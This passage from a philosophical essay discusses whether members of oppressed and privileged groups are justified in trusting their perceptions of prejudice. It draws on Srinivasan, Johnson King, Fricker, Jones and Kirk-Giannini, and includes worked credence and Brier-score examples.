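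In *Radical Internalism* (2020), Zoë Johnson King shares Srinivasan's politics but defends internalism. She objects that Nour and Charles each face only one kind of oppression, whereas in real life several kinds usually operate at once. In her example, Alice, a white woman, feels that her Black colleague Liam is dismissive and slightly aggressive towards her because she is a woman. He replies that people often see Black men as aggressive whatever they do, and reminds her of times when he went out of his way to be polite. Suppose Alice dismisses this because she is sure things are as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks her belief is then poorly justified, even if she has detected real sexism.

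Like Charles, Alice is reliable and has been given misleading evidence that she is not. So if reliability is enough to protect his belief, it should protect hers too. Unlike Charles, though, Alice has two social positions that bear on the question. Being a woman may help her recognise sexism, while being white may lead her to see aggression where there is none. Only the first gives her a reason for confidence.

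Johnson King also argues that Srinivasan leaves out something important, which is whether Nour and Charles have some idea that people like them are good at noticing prejudice. If they do, they have a reason for confidence that internalists can recognise. They need no theory for this. Charles might understand that years at the college have dulled the Warden's instincts without knowing the term "false consciousness". If they have no such idea, it is hard to see why they trust their hunches at all, and their beliefs no longer seem well justified.

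This reply is convincing about Charles, who has specific incidents to think about, but it may set too high a standard for Nour. Many people trust their feeling that someone is angry without having considered how good they are at recognising anger. This seems reasonable until they get evidence that they are bad at it.

Johnson King's own view is that people earn the right to a belief through effort, including finding out what their evidence leaves out. On this view, people should work out where they are privileged and where they are marginalised, then be humble about topics where privilege limits what they see and bold about topics where marginalisation helps them. The advice is useful, but it leaves open how bold or humble to be, and someone like Alice has to follow both parts at once.

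### People who learn to distrust themselves

Charles stands up to the Warden, but many people in his position would not. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Fricker argues that people who suffer this repeatedly may lose confidence in their beliefs. They can lose knowledge as a result, because knowing something requires believing it.

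Fricker takes one of her examples from Simone de Beauvoir's memoirs, which describe a morning in the Luxembourg Gardens. Jean-Paul Sartre spent three hours taking apart an ethical theory Beauvoir had worked out, and afterwards she wondered whether she could think at all. It is not clear how much of this was injustice. Beauvoir also wrote that the discussion showed her many of her opinions were prejudiced or hasty, so Sartre may have given her good reasons to abandon the theory. But losing one argument was a poor reason to doubt her ability to think, and a young woman in 1929 had probably often heard that philosophy was for men.

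In *The Politics of Intellectual Self-Trust* (2012), Karen Jones argues that trusting one's own mind involves feelings and habits as well as beliefs. An accountant may believe, on excellent evidence, that she is good at her job, and still check every sum five times when her male colleagues check theirs once. Her credence in each answer may be right. Telling her to adjust it would not help, because she lacks the ability to rely on it.

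*Gaslighting* takes its name from a play, and later a film, in which a husband convinces his wife that she is losing her mind. Many philosophers define it partly by the gaslighter's motives, such as a wish to control the other person. Kirk-Giannini's *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* defines it by the choice the victim faces, which is to reject what the gaslighter tells her or doubt her own basic competence in some area. Kirk-Giannini argues that this can happen without bad intentions or prejudice. Charles faces such a choice, because either the Warden is wrong or Charles cannot tell an insult from a joke. The Warden's sincerity does not make the choice easier, and may make it harder, because it gives Charles less reason to suspect him.

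The nurse who tells the resident about his lost sleep gives him a similar choice, but she is helping him. So making people doubt their own judgement is not enough reason for them to ignore a remark. They also have to ask how likely they would be to hear it if their judgement were good.

### Whether a rational loss of confidence can be a harm

Suppose Hannah solves a physics problem and is 90 percent confident of her answer. Her teacher glances at it and says that she got it wrong and that girls usually do. A fair teacher would reject 5 percent of correct answers and 95 percent of incorrect ones. A prejudiced teacher would reject every girl's answer, right or wrong. Hannah's confidence should now depend on which kind of teacher she thinks she has.

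| What Hannah thinks of her teacher beforehand | Her credence in her answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.32 |
| Equally likely to be fair or prejudiced | 0.83 |
| Certainly prejudiced | 0.90 |

If she knows that her teacher is prejudiced, his verdict gives her no information, because he would have said the same thing whatever she had written. If she only strongly suspects it, she can still keep most of her confidence. This is a better defence than Dworkin's because it lets her assess how good the evidence about herself is instead of requiring her to ignore it.

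Prejudice does the most damage when its victims have no reason to suspect it. Suppose Hannah's parents, teachers and textbooks all agree that girls are bad at physics, and she knows that they are right about most other things. They convince her that she gets 70 percent of problems right, when the true figure is 95 percent. It may then be rational for her to be only 70 percent confident of each answer. Her average Brier score is

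0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 0.7² = 0.11,

compared with about 0.05 if she knew how good she was. Her beliefs about physics are less accurate because she has responded sensibly to what people told her.

So Hannah's loss of confidence can be rational, because she has handled her evidence well, and still harm her because of what she has lost. In the same way, a woman who receives a forged bank statement may sensibly cancel her holiday, but the forger has still deprived her of it. Hannah's willingness to learn from other people makes her more vulnerable to this harm. She may also stop answering questions in class, so that neither she nor anyone else finds out how often she is right.

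So we should not always tell someone like Hannah that she ought to have been more confident. The people who misled her have done something wrong, even if she has not. She should regain her confidence when she gets better evidence, such as a series of anonymous exam results, and it would then be a mistake to keep making allowances for her gender.

Johnson King's theory has more trouble with such people. In one version of Nour's case, racism has taught her to think that she is bad at political questions, so she never asks whether she might be good at noticing prejudice. Johnson King says that Nour's beliefs are not very well justified, because she has not made the effort to find out, but admits that this seems too harsh on a victim of oppression. The verdict is much easier to accept if Nour had good evidence of her ability and never looked at it than if, like Hannah, she looked and found only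 the evidence that prejudiced people had left her.

### Confident members of privileged groups

If Charles may keep his belief because he is reliable, a rich or white person may be able to use the same defence. Srinivasan tests her view with Thomas, a young man whose whole community supports abortion rights. He cannot shake the feeling that abortion is wrong, and his friends tell him that this shows hatred of women. Srinivasan asks us to suppose that abortion really is wrong and that Thomas is sensitive to this. She believes abortion is permissible, but she thinks he would be justified in ignoring his friends in the imagined case. Her defence therefore does not depend on a person's politics or on whether he belongs to an oppressed group.

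On a pure externalist view, a belief must be more than true to be justified. Suppose the tax cut Veronica supports really would benefit everyone. If her years as an investor have made her reliably good at telling which tax cuts do this, a pure externalist would say that she is justified, and need not worry when people tell her that she believes it only because she is rich. But suppose she supports every tax cut that would save her money, and only three in ten of these benefit everyone. Then her way of forming such beliefs is unreliable, and she is right about this one by luck. Srinivasan says something similar about a white person who is used to privilege and feels discriminated against when people start treating her as an equal. Her hunch may feel just like Nour's, but it is not reliable.

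Sometimes privilege itself makes a belief reliable. Srinivasan considers a man who believes that his wife is submissive, and is right because the way he has always treated her has made her so. His belief is justified by ordinary externalist standards. Srinivasan accepts this and thinks it is part of what makes oppression so troubling.

It is also hard to decide how to describe Veronica's way of forming beliefs. She is using her knowledge of investment, but she is also a rich woman forming an opinion about her own taxes. She could be very reliable under the first description and unreliable under the second. This is the reference class problem again, and externalism does not solve it.

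Internalism can excuse a privileged person who is careful but mistaken, whereas externalism can excuse one who is reliable but careless. Johnson King considers a member of a dominant group who has overwhelming but misleading evidence that the group is marginalised. If she has honestly tried to find out the truth, her confidence may be fairly well justified, even though she is wrong. Johnson King doubts that many such people exist, since most members of dominant groups could discover their position if they tried.

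Neither theory helps Veronica decide what to do when someone tells her that her wealth has biased her. She cannot use her reliability as a reason unless she has some evidence of it. Suppose that only 20 in 100 confident investors are experts who judge such tax cuts correctly 90 percent of the time, and that the other 80 do no better than chance. If Veronica cannot tell which kind she is, she should expect to be right 58 percent of the time:

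0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

Suppose that of 100 people who feel as sure as Charles that they have experienced classism, 90 are right 90 percent of the time and 10 do no better than chance. If Charles knows nothing else about himself, he should expect to be right 86 percent of the time. If these figures were correct, he could remain much more confident than Veronica, but only because good judges were more common among people in his position than in hers, which neither of them could learn from how sure they felt.
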